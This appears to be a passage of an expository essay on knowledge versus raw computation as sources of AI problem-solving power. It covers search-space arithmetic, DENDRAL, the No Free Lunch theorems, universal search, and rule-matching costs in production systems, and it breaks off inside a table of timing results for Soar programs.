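# Knowledge Organisation and Raw Computation as Sources of Intelligence

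## The claim, the rival claim and the terms

Since the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers have disagreed about where the ability to solve hard problems comes from. Some attribute it to knowledge. On their view, a capable person or program knows a great deal, keeps that knowledge well organised and recognises when each piece applies. Others attribute it mainly to raw computation, meaning the number of elementary operations available, regardless of what the machine uses them for. The answer affects whether a laboratory should work on the knowledge in its programs or on larger machines and general methods that can use those machines.

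*Cognitive Economy* (Lenat, Hayes-Roth and Klahr, 1979), a technical note for the RAND Corporation, states the first view compactly. It says that we continually face searches through more or less immense spaces, and that intelligence is "the ability to bring appropriate knowledge to bear, to speed up such searching". On this account, intelligence grows when a system gains knowledge, organises that knowledge better, or refines the conditions under which it applies. The note had a narrower subject, programs that make themselves run faster by adapting to the way people use them. It took the definition as one of its assumptions and did not test it.

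### Searching with and without knowledge

A driver without a map wants to reach a station ten junctions away, in a town where three roads lead on from every junction. The *search space* is the set of all candidate solutions or sequences of steps that a problem allows, and here it holds 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. The *branching factor* is the average number of options at each step, which here is three. If the driver can see the station's clock tower, they can ignore the road at each junction that points most directly away from it. This is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb for deciding which options to try first. It can fail, because the only road to the station may well start off in the wrong direction. Using it leaves two roads at each junction, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes.

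Newell and Simon (1976) gave the general picture before the RAND note, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They described a problem as a test that recognises a solution together with a generator that proposes candidates. If each step opens B new branches, the tree of possibilities grows as B to the power of its depth, and a solver shows intelligence by generating good candidates early. Their smallest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A solver could try numbers until one fits, but with some algebra it can subtract CX and B from both sides and divide by A − C, with only one branch at each step. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, because a system with enough knowledge goes straight to its goal and starts large searches only where its knowledge runs out.

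Lenat and his co-authors wanted programs to hold their knowledge as if-then rules: IF the situation is of a certain kind, THEN take a certain action. The IF part is the *applicability condition*, the test that tells the system in which situations to use the rule. Their three routes to greater intelligence then become three operations on a set of rules:

- Adding knowledge means adding rules. The driver learns that streets with a certain sign are dead ends.
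- Organising knowledge means changing the data structure that holds the rules. The driver sorts them by district and at each junction consults only the local ones. No rule has changed, but the right one turns up sooner.
- Refining applicability means rewriting the IF parts. "Ignore the road that points away from the tower" acquires the exception "unless the railway line lies in between".

*Knowledge organisation* here means the way a system arranges, indexes and links its stored knowledge so that it can find the relevant part with little computation. It distinguishes the 1979 definition from the slogan that knowledge is power, because two systems with the same facts can differ in intelligence depending on how they organise them.

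### What the definition takes for granted

Lenat and colleagues explicitly assumed that heuristic search, guided by rules and running on a single processor, is an adequate model of intelligence. They claimed only that "many" human cognitive activities fit this description.

They also assumed *continuity*, meaning that the character of the environment does not change too radically or too rapidly. A program can confirm from its records that a new heuristic would have helped in the past, but it has reason to expect future help only if there is evidence that the environment stays much the same. If the town reverses its one-way streets overnight, the experienced driver may do worse than a newcomer.

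Lenat (1982) later proposed continuity as the source of a heuristic's power. If the appropriateness of an action varies slowly with both the action and the situation, then a heuristic that worked in one situation will probably work in similar situations, and so will similar heuristics. Newell and Simon had already stated a more basic condition, that the search space must have some pattern. The solver must be able to detect that pattern, and the generator must be able to act on what the solver detects. If solutions are scattered at random, no solver can show more intelligence than another, though it may have better luck. Lenat's proposal adds the condition that the pattern lasts long enough to be worth learning. A related assumption in the RAND note is that knowledge accumulates, and that people or programs seldom have to discard a whole body of it.

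The remaining assumptions concern the resources available in 1979. Computers had limited processing cycles and cheap storage, while *knowledge acquisition* (getting knowledge into a system by hand entry, learning from data or experiment) was slow and expensive. The three men therefore recommended making acquisition faster and storing results rather than computing them again. They granted that the shortage of cycles and the difficulty of acquisition might not persist. That concession affects not only the recommendations but also the definition of intelligence as faster search, because a machine with unlimited cycles would have no use for intelligence in this sense.

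### The Knowledge Principle and its rival

Eight years later Lenat returned to the subject with Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who helped build DENDRAL, a chemistry program whose rules could cut tens of millions of candidate molecular structures to one. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) proposed that when a system handles a complex task very competently, the main reason is the specific knowledge it can draw on, including the facts, representations, methods and heuristics of its field. They called this the *Knowledge Principle*, and held that only a small part of this knowledge carries over to another field without losing most of its power.

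They also guessed that each new rule would bring a growing return until the program reached the level of an ordinary practitioner, and a shrinking return after that, when new rules would mostly cover rare cases. For many narrow but useful tasks, they thought 50 to 1,000 rules would be enough for competence. They listed areas where the principle might fail or even do harm, including perception, movement, and tasks that already have an adequate algorithm.

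Lenat and Feigenbaum called the strong form of the principle the "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis". It holds that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated, still undiscovered control structure, because "control strategies are knowledge, and a standard evaluator can apply them". A control strategy is a policy about what to do next, such as working backwards from the goal, or dropping an unpromising line and trying an analogy. If such policies are themselves items of knowledge, a clever reasoning engine has little left to contribute. The emphasis has shifted from the 1979 note, which was concerned with organisation. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed to leave the problem of finding relevant entries in a very large knowledge base until they had the knowledge base and could see what the problem looked like.

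The rival claim is that general methods that can use more computation work best in the long run, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton (2019) put the claim this way in *The Bitter Lesson* and added that researchers rely on human knowledge because they work as if the computation available to them were constant.

Both positions predate the RAND note. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert quote a 1974 passage in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert contrast a "Power strategy" with a "Knowledge strategy". The Power strategy is to seek uniform improvements that do not depend on the particular data, including better search algorithms and new kinds of computer. The Knowledge strategy is to seek better ways to express, recognise and use particular pieces of knowledge. Minsky and Papert suspected that a very intelligent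 person might differ from others because of "knowledge-organizing knowledge", and that the person's thought processes might otherwise be little different from a child's.

By contrast, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) estimated that computers were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and blamed that gap for the field's disappointing progress. Moravec compared the problem to flight, writing that "with enough power anything will fly". Flight is extremely difficult with a weak engine, but a crude machine is easy to refine once it is in the air.

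*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply held among John McCarthy's files at Stanford, flatly denies Moravec's assertion that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. It doubts that the ideas of the time would necessarily suffice even with a billion times the processing power, and argues that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. Yet it allows that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in power. One can therefore think extra power unnecessary in principle and still expect methods that use it to succeed first. Sutton's claim is about which methods win in practice as machines improve, not about whether the extra power is necessary in principle.

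### Why the two are hard to separate

Much knowledge is the saved result of earlier computation. In the RAND note, Lenat and his co-authors describe a hierarchy of such results. Condensing an open-ended search in hindsight produces a heuristic. A search by deduction can produce an algorithm with far fewer branches, and a calculation can produce an entry in a table. The driver who tries 900 routes and writes down the one that worked has also turned computation into knowledge.

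Several techniques deliberately turn computation into stored knowledge. *Caching* stores a computed result so that the system can look it up later. *Chunking* turns the solution to a subproblem into a new rule that the system can apply directly. *Distillation* trains a network to immediately give the answer that a slower process reached by search or long reasoning. Anyone who examines the system afterwards finds the knowledge but may miss the computation that produced it.

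Using knowledge also depends on computation. Before a system can apply a rule, it has to test the rule's applicability conditions, and these tests take computation even when no rule fits. This computation is the *match cost*. A driver who reads through a thousand unsorted rules at every junction could easily arrive later than one who doesn't consult them.

The word "knowledge" can also be stretched to cover procedures. Alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice of move, contains no facts about chess. The strong form of the Knowledge Principle counts it as knowledge because it is a control strategy, while for Sutton's side it is a natural example of a general method that makes good use of computation, so both camps can claim its successes. Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that people cite the trade-off between knowledge and search to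 show that search comes first, but that it also supports the opposite argument, because a system that searches must already have, or somehow find, a method for searching. A strong program is therefore little evidence for either side until somebody establishes whether its rules or the number of operations behind them made it stronger.

### Questions that measurement can settle

One way to compare knowledge and computation is to reduce one and measure how much more of the other is needed to keep performance the same. Moravec made a rough estimate of this trade-off for some image-processing operations. A program in interpreted Lisp, a high-level language, would need 10 to 100 times as much computing as tightly hand-written machine code, but it would take less time to design, so the extra computing would replace human effort and skill.

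The rate may depend on the size of the problem. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that faster or more parallel hardware cuts the running time by a constant factor, whereas knowledge may "chip at the exponent". In the example of the town, a machine three times as fast can examine three times as many routes, enough for exactly one more junction. The heuristic that reduces the choice at each junction from three roads to two cuts the number of routes by a factor of about 58 over ten junctions and more than 3,000 over twenty. They accepted an important exception for fixed targets, such as beating every human at chess, where a large enough constant factor could solve the problem without their principle.

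The saving has to cover its own expenses, too. Let trying one candidate cost *c*, let checking the rules add *m* for each candidate tried, and let the knowledge reduce the number of candidates from N₀ to N₁. If acquiring the knowledge costs A, spread over *n* problems, then knowledge pays when

A/n + N₁(c + m) < N₀c.

Using the town's figures and ignoring A, the advantage would disappear only if checking the rules took more than 56 times as much computation as trying a route. For a system that learns from data, A is largely *training compute*, the computation that fits a model's parameters before anyone uses it. The other terms are *test-time compute*, the computation the system does on a particular problem when somebody poses it.

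Cheaper operations lower *c* and *m* together. If people enter the knowledge by hand, A stays the same and knowledge becomes less advantageous relative to raw computation, which is the rival claim in brief. If people move on to harder problems at the same time, N₀ grows exponentially and can outpace the fall in price, which is Lenat and Feigenbaum's answer. If a machine acquires the knowledge by computing, A falls as well. A *self-improving system*, one that changes its own knowledge, code or parameters and so performs better later, has to draw A from the same stock of operations that it needs for the problems.

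## How knowledge shrinks a search

The paths in any search multiply at every step, as the routes through the town do, so b options at each of d steps make bᵈ paths. With 30 options and eight steps, there are 30⁸ = 656,100,000,000 paths. A machine that checks a million paths a second would need about seven and a half days to check them all. The last step takes nearly all of that time, because the seven earlier levels of the tree together add only about 3 per cent.

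Doubling the machine's speed halves the time a search takes, but it barely increases how many steps ahead the machine can search in a week, because each extra step multiplies the work by 30. The extra depth x from one doubling satisfies 30ˣ = 2, so x = log 2 / log 30, or about 0.2 of a step. The machine's speed has to double about five times before it can search one step further in the same time.

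If the original machine has a rule that leaves five plausible options at each step, the number of paths falls to 5⁸ = 390,625, and the search takes less than half a second. To get the same result from hardware, an engineer would have to make the machine 6⁸ ≈ 1.68 million times faster, which is almost 21 doublings. The rule saves so much because it applies at every step and its savings multiply. But the search still grows exponentially, and Newell and Simon pointed out that a more selective generator usually only lowers the rate of branching, which postpones the explosion. With five options per step, a search of about 17 steps again takes a week.

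Knowing a halfway point also shrinks the search. Given a position four steps along a solution, the solver can search from the start to that position and then from there to the end. That takes 2 × 30⁴ = 1,620,000 paths, 405,000 times fewer than a full search, because the sizes of the two halves add instead of multiplying. *The Ubiquity of Discovery* (Lenat, 1977) gives the example of driving from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to MIT. The traveller first finds a route using only the main highways, then makes a few small searches, such as how to get from the Boston exit to the campus.

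The method relies on assumptions that can fail, for instance that two big roads connect wherever they pass close to each other. The solver may also have several candidates for the halfway point and no way to choose among them. With 100 candidates, it might have to search onward from every one, for a total of up to 82 million paths. That is still 8,000 times fewer paths than in the blind search.

A rule that is sometimes wrong can lose most of its value. Suppose the problem has only one solution and the five-option rule keeps the correct option 95 per cent of the time, independently at each step. The chance that it keeps the whole solution is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. If the solver falls back on the full search whenever the rule fails, it tries about 221 billion paths on average, and the rule reduces the search by a factor of three instead of 1.68 million. If the rule were 99.9 per cent reliable,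 the average reduction would be a factor of about 125. A better program would widen the choice gradually before trying everything, but the example shows why the 1979 definition counts refining a rule's conditions as a separate route to intelligence.

### DENDRAL and the 43 million structures

Lenat and Feigenbaum gave a real example of such a reduction from the chemistry program DENDRAL. Its task was to find the structure of a molecule with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, meaning which atoms bond to which. They listed how many candidate structures remained after each source of information was applied. The last two columns below express each reduction as a factor and in bits. One bit is one halving, so a factor of F is log₂F bits.

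| Source of information | Structures left | Reduced by a factor of | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology (limits of three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 | – | – |
| Chemical topology (valences) | 14,715,814 | 2.91 | 1.54 |
| Mass spectrum (heuristics) | 1,284,792 | 11.45 | 3.52 |
| Chemistry (first principles) | 1,074,648 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| NMR (interpretation rules) | 1 | 1,074,648 | 20.04 |

Valence is the number of bonds that each kind of atom forms. To produce a mass spectrum, an instrument breaks the molecule into fragments and records their masses. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) uses magnetic fields to detect particular kinds of structure in the molecule. The total reduction is about 25.4 bits, and the NMR row accounts for 79 per cent of it.

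The factors in the last column depend on the order of the rows, so they do not measure the value of each source. Suppose that rule A leaves 10 of 100 candidates, rule B leaves 20, and the two together leave 8. If A is applied first, it reduces the candidates by a factor of 10, and B then reduces them by only 1.25. If B is applied first, its factor is 5 and A's is 2.5. The product is 12.5 in either order.

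The mass spectrum might have contributed almost nothing if the NMR rules had come first. *Applications of artificial intelligence for chemical inference* (1973) describes a program, AMINE, that inferred the structures of amines from only their formulas and NMR spectra. In tests on 102 amines, it was accurate and selective, even for large molecules with many millions of possible structures.

The table also mixes general knowledge of chemistry with measurements of the particular sample, such as its mass and NMR spectra. *Heuristic DENDRAL* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) described a program that receives the mass spectrum and the formula as data and uses heuristic rules to infer constraints from them. *On Generality of Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971) likewise treated NMR as a second source of data. Without such a measurement, no amount of general chemistry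 can determine which of several million possible molecules is in the sample. The two rows that use measurements account for a factor of about 12.3 million, and the two that use only general chemistry account for a factor of about 3.5.

Still, the rules for reading the spectra are stored knowledge, and they save the program most of the generating and testing. Without them, a program could generate all 14.7 million structures that the valences allow, predict a spectrum for each and keep the best match. It would use the same evidence and, if its predictions were accurate enough, reach the same answer. With the rules, it can first extract constraints from the spectrum and then generate only the structures that satisfy them.

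This affects the comparison Lenat and Feigenbaum drew from the table. They wrote that somebody who wanted to speed up a blind search by a factor of 43 million could perhaps build a machine with 43 million processors by 1995, or could have talked to chemists in 1965 and encoded what they knew. The processors could replace the interpretation rules, but the search would still need the spectra and a theory that predicts spectra well enough to test each candidate. So in DENDRAL's case, computing power could substitute for one part of the knowledge only if the program already had another part.

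### How much knowledge is enough

Feigenbaum later said the 1971 paper was the first to publish the generalisation "knowledge is power", drawn from the DENDRAL work. By 1987 he and Lenat had described in more detail how performance should rise with knowledge, and they marked three thresholds on the curve.

The *well-formedness threshold* is the minimum that a solver must know to formulate the task. Lenat and Feigenbaum added that finding a good representation is a large part of solving a problem. In an example from Newell and Simon, a chessboard has lost two diagonally opposite corners, and a solver must try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two adjacent squares. The solver could try every arrangement, or it could notice that the missing corners have the same colour. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. Newell and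 Simon conceded that changing the representation may only move the search from the space of arrangements to the space of possible representations.

The *competence threshold* is the level of a typical practitioner, where the benefit of each new rule stops growing and starts to shrink. Lenat and Feigenbaum considered adding knowledge and adding search about equally worthwhile above this level, because otherwise ordinary practitioners would have acquired the extra knowledge. At the *total expert threshold*, the system also handles almost all the rare cases, and further rules add even less. They estimated that about twice as many rules as competence requires would take a system much of the way there.

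A simple model makes the rising part of the curve plausible. In the problem with 656 billion paths, suppose the machine can search one million and each new rule halves the number that remain. After 19 rules, about 1.25 million paths are left and the machine still fails. The twentieth rule brings the number below one million, and the machine succeeds. Further rules only make it faster. A count of solved problems would therefore show no gain from the first 19 rules, although each halved the search just as the twentieth did. If a program faces many problems of different sizes, these sudden successes come at different points and could combine into a curve that rises steeply and then flattens.

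Lenat and Feigenbaum supported their account with evidence from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, which gave medical advice, worked backwards exhaustively from possible conclusions. R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation had used since 1981, worked forwards exhaustively from the facts. Both programs reasoned in very simple ways, so Lenat and Feigenbaum inferred that the programs' power came from their rules. They also cited thousands of later systems, in fields from geology to financial services.

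That is fair evidence that a large store of specific rules can make a simple reasoning procedure useful, but it shows little about the shape of the curve. To test the three thresholds, somebody would have to run one program on the same problems with 50, 100 and 500 rules and plot the results. Lenat and Feigenbaum reported no such measurements. The DENDRAL table cannot replace them, because it covers only one molecule and its largest gain depends on an additional measurement.

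### When every problem is equally likely

All of these savings depend on some regularity in the problem. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready analysed the extreme case, in which every possible problem has equal weight. A problem here assigns a score from a finite set to each of a finite number of places to look. Averaged over all such problems, any two search methods that never look in the same place twice have the same chance of having seen any particular sequence of scores after a given number of looks. By any measure that depends only on the scores seen, neither method is better on average than the other or than looking at random.

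An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens the boxes from left to right. Another opens the left box first and uses what it finds to choose the next box. Each searcher finds a coin by the first look in four of the eight arrangements, by the second in six and by the third in seven. The second searcher gains nothing by adapting because, across all eight arrangements, the contents of the left box are unrelated to the contents of the others. If all problems are equally likely, a searcher cannot use what it has seen to predict what it has not yet seen.

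The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal weights, which is a strange description of the problems people face. Suppose a problem marks each of the 656 billion paths as a success or a failure. There are 2 to the power of 656 billion such problems, and fewer than 2 to the power of about 8 billion of them can be described in a gigabyte. These describable problems, which include those of algebra and organic chemistry, together count for practically nothing in an equal-weight average. The average instead reflects the enormous majority, which are patternless tables of successes and failures.

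The theorems also count only the candidates a method checks, not the computation it uses to choose them. They assume that the method learns about the problem only from the candidates' scores. A solver that can read the equation AX + B = CX + D has information that no sequence of scores gives it.

Both sides of the dispute over knowledge and computation can accept the theorems. A method that does better than chance on a set of problems must somehow fit the regularities of that set. Wolpert and Macready's result does not determine whether the fit must come from thousands of specific rules or can come from one very general expectation, such as that similar actions have similar results. It also does not determine whether people must supply the fit or a machine can learn it.

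### Trying every program

One general method searches through programs and lets each one try to produce a solution. It comes with a guarantee for every problem whose solutions a machine can check. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025), a theoretical paper from Amazon's cloud computing division, traces the method to Leonid Levin's 1973 work and Ray Solomonoff's later development of it.

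It works in rounds. In round k, the search takes every program up to k bits long, runs a program of ℓ bits for 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps (with ℓ as the l in the exponent), and checks any answer that comes out. Short programs get most of the time, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share. Every program sooner or later gets as much time as it needs. If some program of L bits solves the problem in T steps, including the check, the universal search solves it in a time of at most

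2ᴸ × T,

apart from a constant factor for running one program inside another. The searcher does not have to know which program will work, or even that a good one exists.

The factor 2ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, makes universal search impractical for long programs. The search needs about a billion steps to find a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, which is feasible. For a 100-bit program with the same running time, it needs about 10³³ steps. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would take some 40 million years, and useful programs are usually much longer than 100 bits.

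The same formula covers blind search. Choosing one path among 656 billion takes log₂(30⁸) ≈ 39.3 bits, so a program that prints the right path needs about 39.3 bits, plus a few for the print command. Since 2^39.3 is roughly 656 billion, the formula brings back the original number of paths. On a patternless problem, universal search can do no better than this, so it does not contradict Wolpert and Macready. It beats blind search when some program that produces the answer is shorter than the answer written out and does not take too long to run.

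Prior knowledge makes such programs shorter. Achille and Soatto report Solomonoff's observation that a solver can encode new solutions more briefly by reusing parts of old ones. Suppose a routine takes 200 bits to write from scratch. If the solver keeps it in a library of 1,024 equally likely routines, it can name the routine in ten bits. Any solution that uses the routine once becomes 190 bits shorter, and the bound on the search time falls by a factor of 2¹⁹⁰. In mathematics, citing a theorem by name similarly replaces a long sequence of steps.

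Adding a library slows the search for programs that don't use it. Short codes are scarce, so if the search gives half its time to programs that use the library, all the others get half the time they had before and take twice as long to find. That slowdown is small here, but a solver that spends nearly all its time on the wrong library may be much slower than one with no library. The formula also leaves out the time needed to find the right entry, which matters more as the library grows.

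### Speed-up measured in bits

Achille and Soatto apply this reasoning to language models that work through a problem step by step in writing before they answer. Such a model works partly at random, so the length of one successful attempt is a poor measure of the effort. Consider a secret number of n bits that a solver can find only by trial. If the solver guesses the first k bits and tries every possibility for the rest, a successful attempt takes only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ trials, but the guess is right with probability 1/2ᵏ. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length of a successful attempt by its probability, which gives 2ⁿ in this example however many bits the solver guesses. They call this quantity *proper time* and show that a systematic search guided by the model's probabilities can find the solution after visiting at most about twice that number of points.

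Training can make the successful attempt more probable. If it shortens the description of the solution by I bits, the attempt becomes 2ᴵ times as likely and the proper time falls by the same factor:

log₂(speed-up) = I.

Here I is the *algorithmic mutual information* between the training data and the solution, the number of bits by which having the data shortens a description of the solution. The same equation holds for a hint in the user's request, so ten well-chosen bits reduce the time by a factor of 1,024, for example from 17 hours to one minute. The equation follows from the definition of proper time in a line of algebra, as Achille and Soatto acknowledge. Their substantive claim is that proper time measures the real work of a search.

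The equation expresses both knowledge and computation in bits. Doubling the machine's speed is worth one bit on any problem. The rule that leaves five options out of 30 is worth log₂6 ≈ 2.6 bits at each step, or 20.7 bits over eight steps and 41.4 over sixteen. Lenat and Feigenbaum's remark that knowledge can chip at the exponent refers to this kind of gain, which grows with the depth of the problem.

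These bits measure how much the knowledge helps in finding one solution, which can be very different from the number of bits needed to store the knowledge. A rule that takes up thousands of bits in memory may provide 20 bits on each of a million problems.

A solver with more time needs less knowledge. If an untrained search would take time τ and the time limit is T, the solver needs at least log₂τ − log₂T bits of relevant information. Each doubling of T removes one bit, until brute force is enough. Achille and Soatto call a model with that much time a savant, because it solves every task without having learned anything that carries over to others. They warn that a model may learn less as its time limit grows, and recommend penalising it during training for the time it uses.

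Past experience can speed up a search only so much. If the same process generates the old problems and the new one, the old problems can help only by providing information about that process. The logarithm of the speed-up therefore cannot exceed the length of the shortest program that describes the process. (Achille and Soatto state this result as an equality in one place, but their derivation supports only an upper limit.) If 30 bits describe the process completely, no amount of data can speed up the search by more than a factor of about a billion. So experience can bring the largest gains in a complicated world whose details recur, because a simple world has little to learn.

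Human language seems to be complicated in this way. Achille and Soatto assume that the information shared by two long stretches of text keeps growing as a power of their length, with an exponent β of about 0.8. Their illustration is a world with an endless supply of fixed facts, a few of which come up constantly and most very rarely. In such a world, ten times as much text contains only about 6.3 times as many different facts. For a solution of length T and n units of training text, they derive

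log(speed-up) = Tᵝ − βT/n¹⁻ᵝ.

The first term is the most that training can give, and it is larger for longer solutions. The second is the shortfall, which shrinks as the training data grow. With β at 0.8, halving the shortfall takes 32 times as much data. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected similar diminishing returns above the competence threshold, also because most of what remains to be learned is rarely useful. But the formula rests on an assumption about text that Achille and Soatto extend to reasoning. They also say that it clearly underestimates the data needed to train a model from scratch.

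These results apply to tasks with a reliable check, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. Without one, a solver also has to learn what counts as success, and more search cannot guarantee a correct answer. The proofs also assume that looking up the model's probabilities takes no computation. A real system has to compute them at every point it visits, and a model with more knowledge usually needs more computation each time. If extra knowledge saves ten bits on a problem, it shortens the search by a factor of about a thousand, but if it also makes each lookup take a thousand times as long, the solver finishes at about the same time as before.

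## Finding the knowledge that applies

How long a lookup takes depends on how the system finds the relevant knowledge. Lenat and colleagues noted that a rule-based program needs additional knowledge to locate the rules whose conditions might hold and to choose among those whose conditions do hold.

Researchers have studied the problem closely in *production systems*, which are programs made of if-then rules. The rules act on a *working memory*, a store of facts about the current situation. *Rete* (Forgy, 1982) describes how such a program runs. The program compares the rules' conditions with the facts and collects every rule whose conditions all hold. It then chooses one, carries out its actions, which usually change the facts, and starts again. If no rule matches, the program stops.

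In Forgy's algebra example, working memory holds a goal to simplify expression 17 and a description of that expression as 0 × X. One rule applies when there is a goal to simplify an expression whose first argument is 0 and whose operator is a multiplication sign. The two facts match these conditions, so the program carries out the rule's action, which deletes the operator and the second argument and leaves 0. A similar rule for 0 + X doesn't match because it requires a plus sign.

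When several rules match, choosing between them may require more knowledge. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, describe Soar, a rule-based system they built to model human thinking. In their example of a baseball pitcher, one rule adds the fact that the batter is left-handed, two more propose a curve ball and a fast ball, and a fourth adds a preference for the curve. If no rule settles the choice, Soar treats it as a new problem. In one case, the model retrieves a memory of a windy game in which a fast ball to a left-handed batter led to a home run, so it adds a preference for the curve. It then stores a new rule that tests only for the wind, the left-handed batter and the two proposed pitches.

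### Matching many rules against many facts

The simplest matcher compares every condition of every rule with every fact on every cycle. With 1,000 rules of three conditions each and 300 facts, it makes 900,000 comparisons before any rule can fire. Doubling the number of rules doubles the comparisons. The matcher must also check that the facts fit together, for example that the goal and the description refer to the same expression. Forgy noted that some systems spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on matching.

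Earlier programs reduced the work by using a few features of each fact to index the rules that might match, then checking those rules one by one. Forgy's Rete algorithm (the name is Latin for "network") removes the one-by-one check by turning all the rules' conditions into one network of small tests. A new fact enters at the top and moves down as long as it passes each test. Further down, the network joins facts that satisfy different conditions of the same rule if they agree on any shared variable. When a combination of facts reaches the bottom, its rule matches.

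The network saves work mostly by not repeating it. It stores partial matches between cycles, so it processes only the facts that have changed. It also runs a test once when several rules share it. The rules for 0 × X and 0 + X each need five tests on single facts, but four of the five are the same, so the network makes six tests instead of ten.

Forgy showed that the time for one cycle grows with the logarithm of the number of rules in the best case and in proportion to that number in the worst. Going from a thousand rules to a million would therefore multiply the time by between two and a thousand, depending on the rules and facts. He also warned that the method is inefficient when most facts change on every cycle, because the stored matches are then of little use.

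### When a rule is worth testing

Knowledge can slow a system down even when all of it is correct. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, calls this the *utility problem*, a term he takes from Steven Minton. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, had already stated the condition for avoiding it: the total benefit of applying the knowledge must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Minton's formula puts this in terms of a single rule:

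utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average match cost.

Suppose a rule saves 100 milliseconds when it applies, which happens on 1 per cent of problems. Its average saving is 1 millisecond per problem. If the system takes 2 milliseconds to test the rule on every problem, the rule slows it by an average of 1 millisecond per problem. If somebody rewrites the rule's conditions so that the test takes 0.2 milliseconds, the same advice gives a net saving of 0.8 milliseconds per problem.

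Minton and his colleagues worked on PRODIGY, a problem solver that learned rules for guiding its search by explaining why earlier choices had succeeded or failed. It used training problems to estimate the three quantities in the formula, and it discarded rules that slowed it down overall. One module simplified the conditions of new rules to make them faster to test.

Simplifying can go further if the system tolerates some mistakes. Suppose dropping a condition from the rule above reduces the test to 0.2 milliseconds, but the rule now applies wrongly on 0.3 per cent of problems and wastes 100 milliseconds each time. The average gain is 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5 milliseconds, still much better than the exact rule with the slow test. *Approximating Learned Search Control Knowledge* describes a system called ULS that uses such approximations and searches through whole sets of rules to find a useful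 set.

Evaluating rules as a set makes sense because their savings can overlap. Suppose two rules each save an average of 1 millisecond by removing the same useless branch, and each takes 0.6 milliseconds to test. Either rule alone gives a net saving of 0.4 milliseconds, so a program that evaluated them separately would keep both. Together they still save only 1 millisecond but take 1.2 to test, which makes the system 0.2 milliseconds slower than it would be with neither rule.

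What PRODIGY could usefully learn also depended on how the problem was described to it. According to *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, this kind of learning fails to speed up problem solving in some domains, and it succeeds when the system can find explanations that are not recursive. A recursive explanation refers back to itself, as when one block cannot move because a second is on top of it, and the second cannot move because a third is on top of that. A learner that spells out such an explanation may need a separate rule for every height of tower. The paper also predicts that STATIC, a program that analyses a domain's description without solving training problems, can do as well as PRODIGY's learning in some cases.

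A rule's savings multiply at every step, so a deeper search can justify a slower test. Doorenbos gives the example of a rule that always removes one option at each step. With 30 options and eight steps, this cuts the search by a factor of only 1.31, so the rule saves time overall if testing it adds less than 31 per cent to the time each step takes. With 16 steps the factor is 1.72, and the test can add up to 72 per cent. Both the total matching time and the saving grow exponentially with depth.

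### Rules that repeat the search

A single rule can take a great deal of computation to test. Suppose the driver from the first section has the whole map in working memory, with one fact for each road, and uses this rule: IF a road leads from here to some junction, another road leads from that junction to a further one, and so on for ten roads, and the tenth ends at the station, THEN take the first road. The rule is correct and covers every possible route. But to find out whether it applies, the matcher has to do the whole blind search, following 3 roads, then 9, then 27, until it has examined all 59,049 routes.

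Soar can create such rules by chunking. Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom studied these "expensive chunks" in 1990. According to Doorenbos, their remedy was to restrict how the system represents facts. With *unique attributes*, each attribute of an object has a single value, and the time to match any one rule grows only in proportion to the number of facts and the number of conditions.

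In the town, the restriction means a junction can no longer have three values for "road" and needs separate attributes, such as "left road", "middle road" and "right road". A rule can then describe one route (left, left, right and so on), and the matcher follows it without branching. However, one general rule for routes of three roads becomes 27 specific ones. Doorenbos makes the same point about colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours. One unrestricted rule can test whether any legal colouring exists, but under the restriction the system needs a separate rule for each colouring, and the number of colourings grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

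The restriction therefore removes expensive rules but may require many more cheap ones, and these can add up to a slow system too.

### A hundred thousand rules

Doorenbos tested systems with very many rules, each of which takes little computation to match. He took seven Soar programs written for various purposes, one by himself and the rest by other people, and let each solve randomly generated problems until it had learned at least 100,000 rules. He timed each program on a set of test problems before and after this training. He did everything twice, once with Rete and once with Rete/UL, his improved version. Times are in seconds of processor time.

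| Program and task | Rules learned | Rete, before | Rete, after | Rete/UL, before | Rete/UL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler (circuit boards) | 105,015 | 805.0 | 1,641.0 | 756.3 | 174.6 |
| Dispatcher (routing messages) | 113,938 | 2,330.2 | 3,253.0 | 1,949.6 | 574.2 |
| Merle (factory scheduling) | 105,699 | 1,255.5 | 13,278.3 | 958.5 | 624.2 |
| Sched (job-shop scheduling) | 116,968 | 342.7 | 5,530.6 | 276.0 | 213.7 |
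| Radar (classifying aircraft) | 105,207 | 40.5 | 1,614.1 | 32.4 | 152.9 |
| SCA-Fixed (learning concepts) | 154,251 | 54.6 | 2,677.8 | 55.4 | 66.5 |
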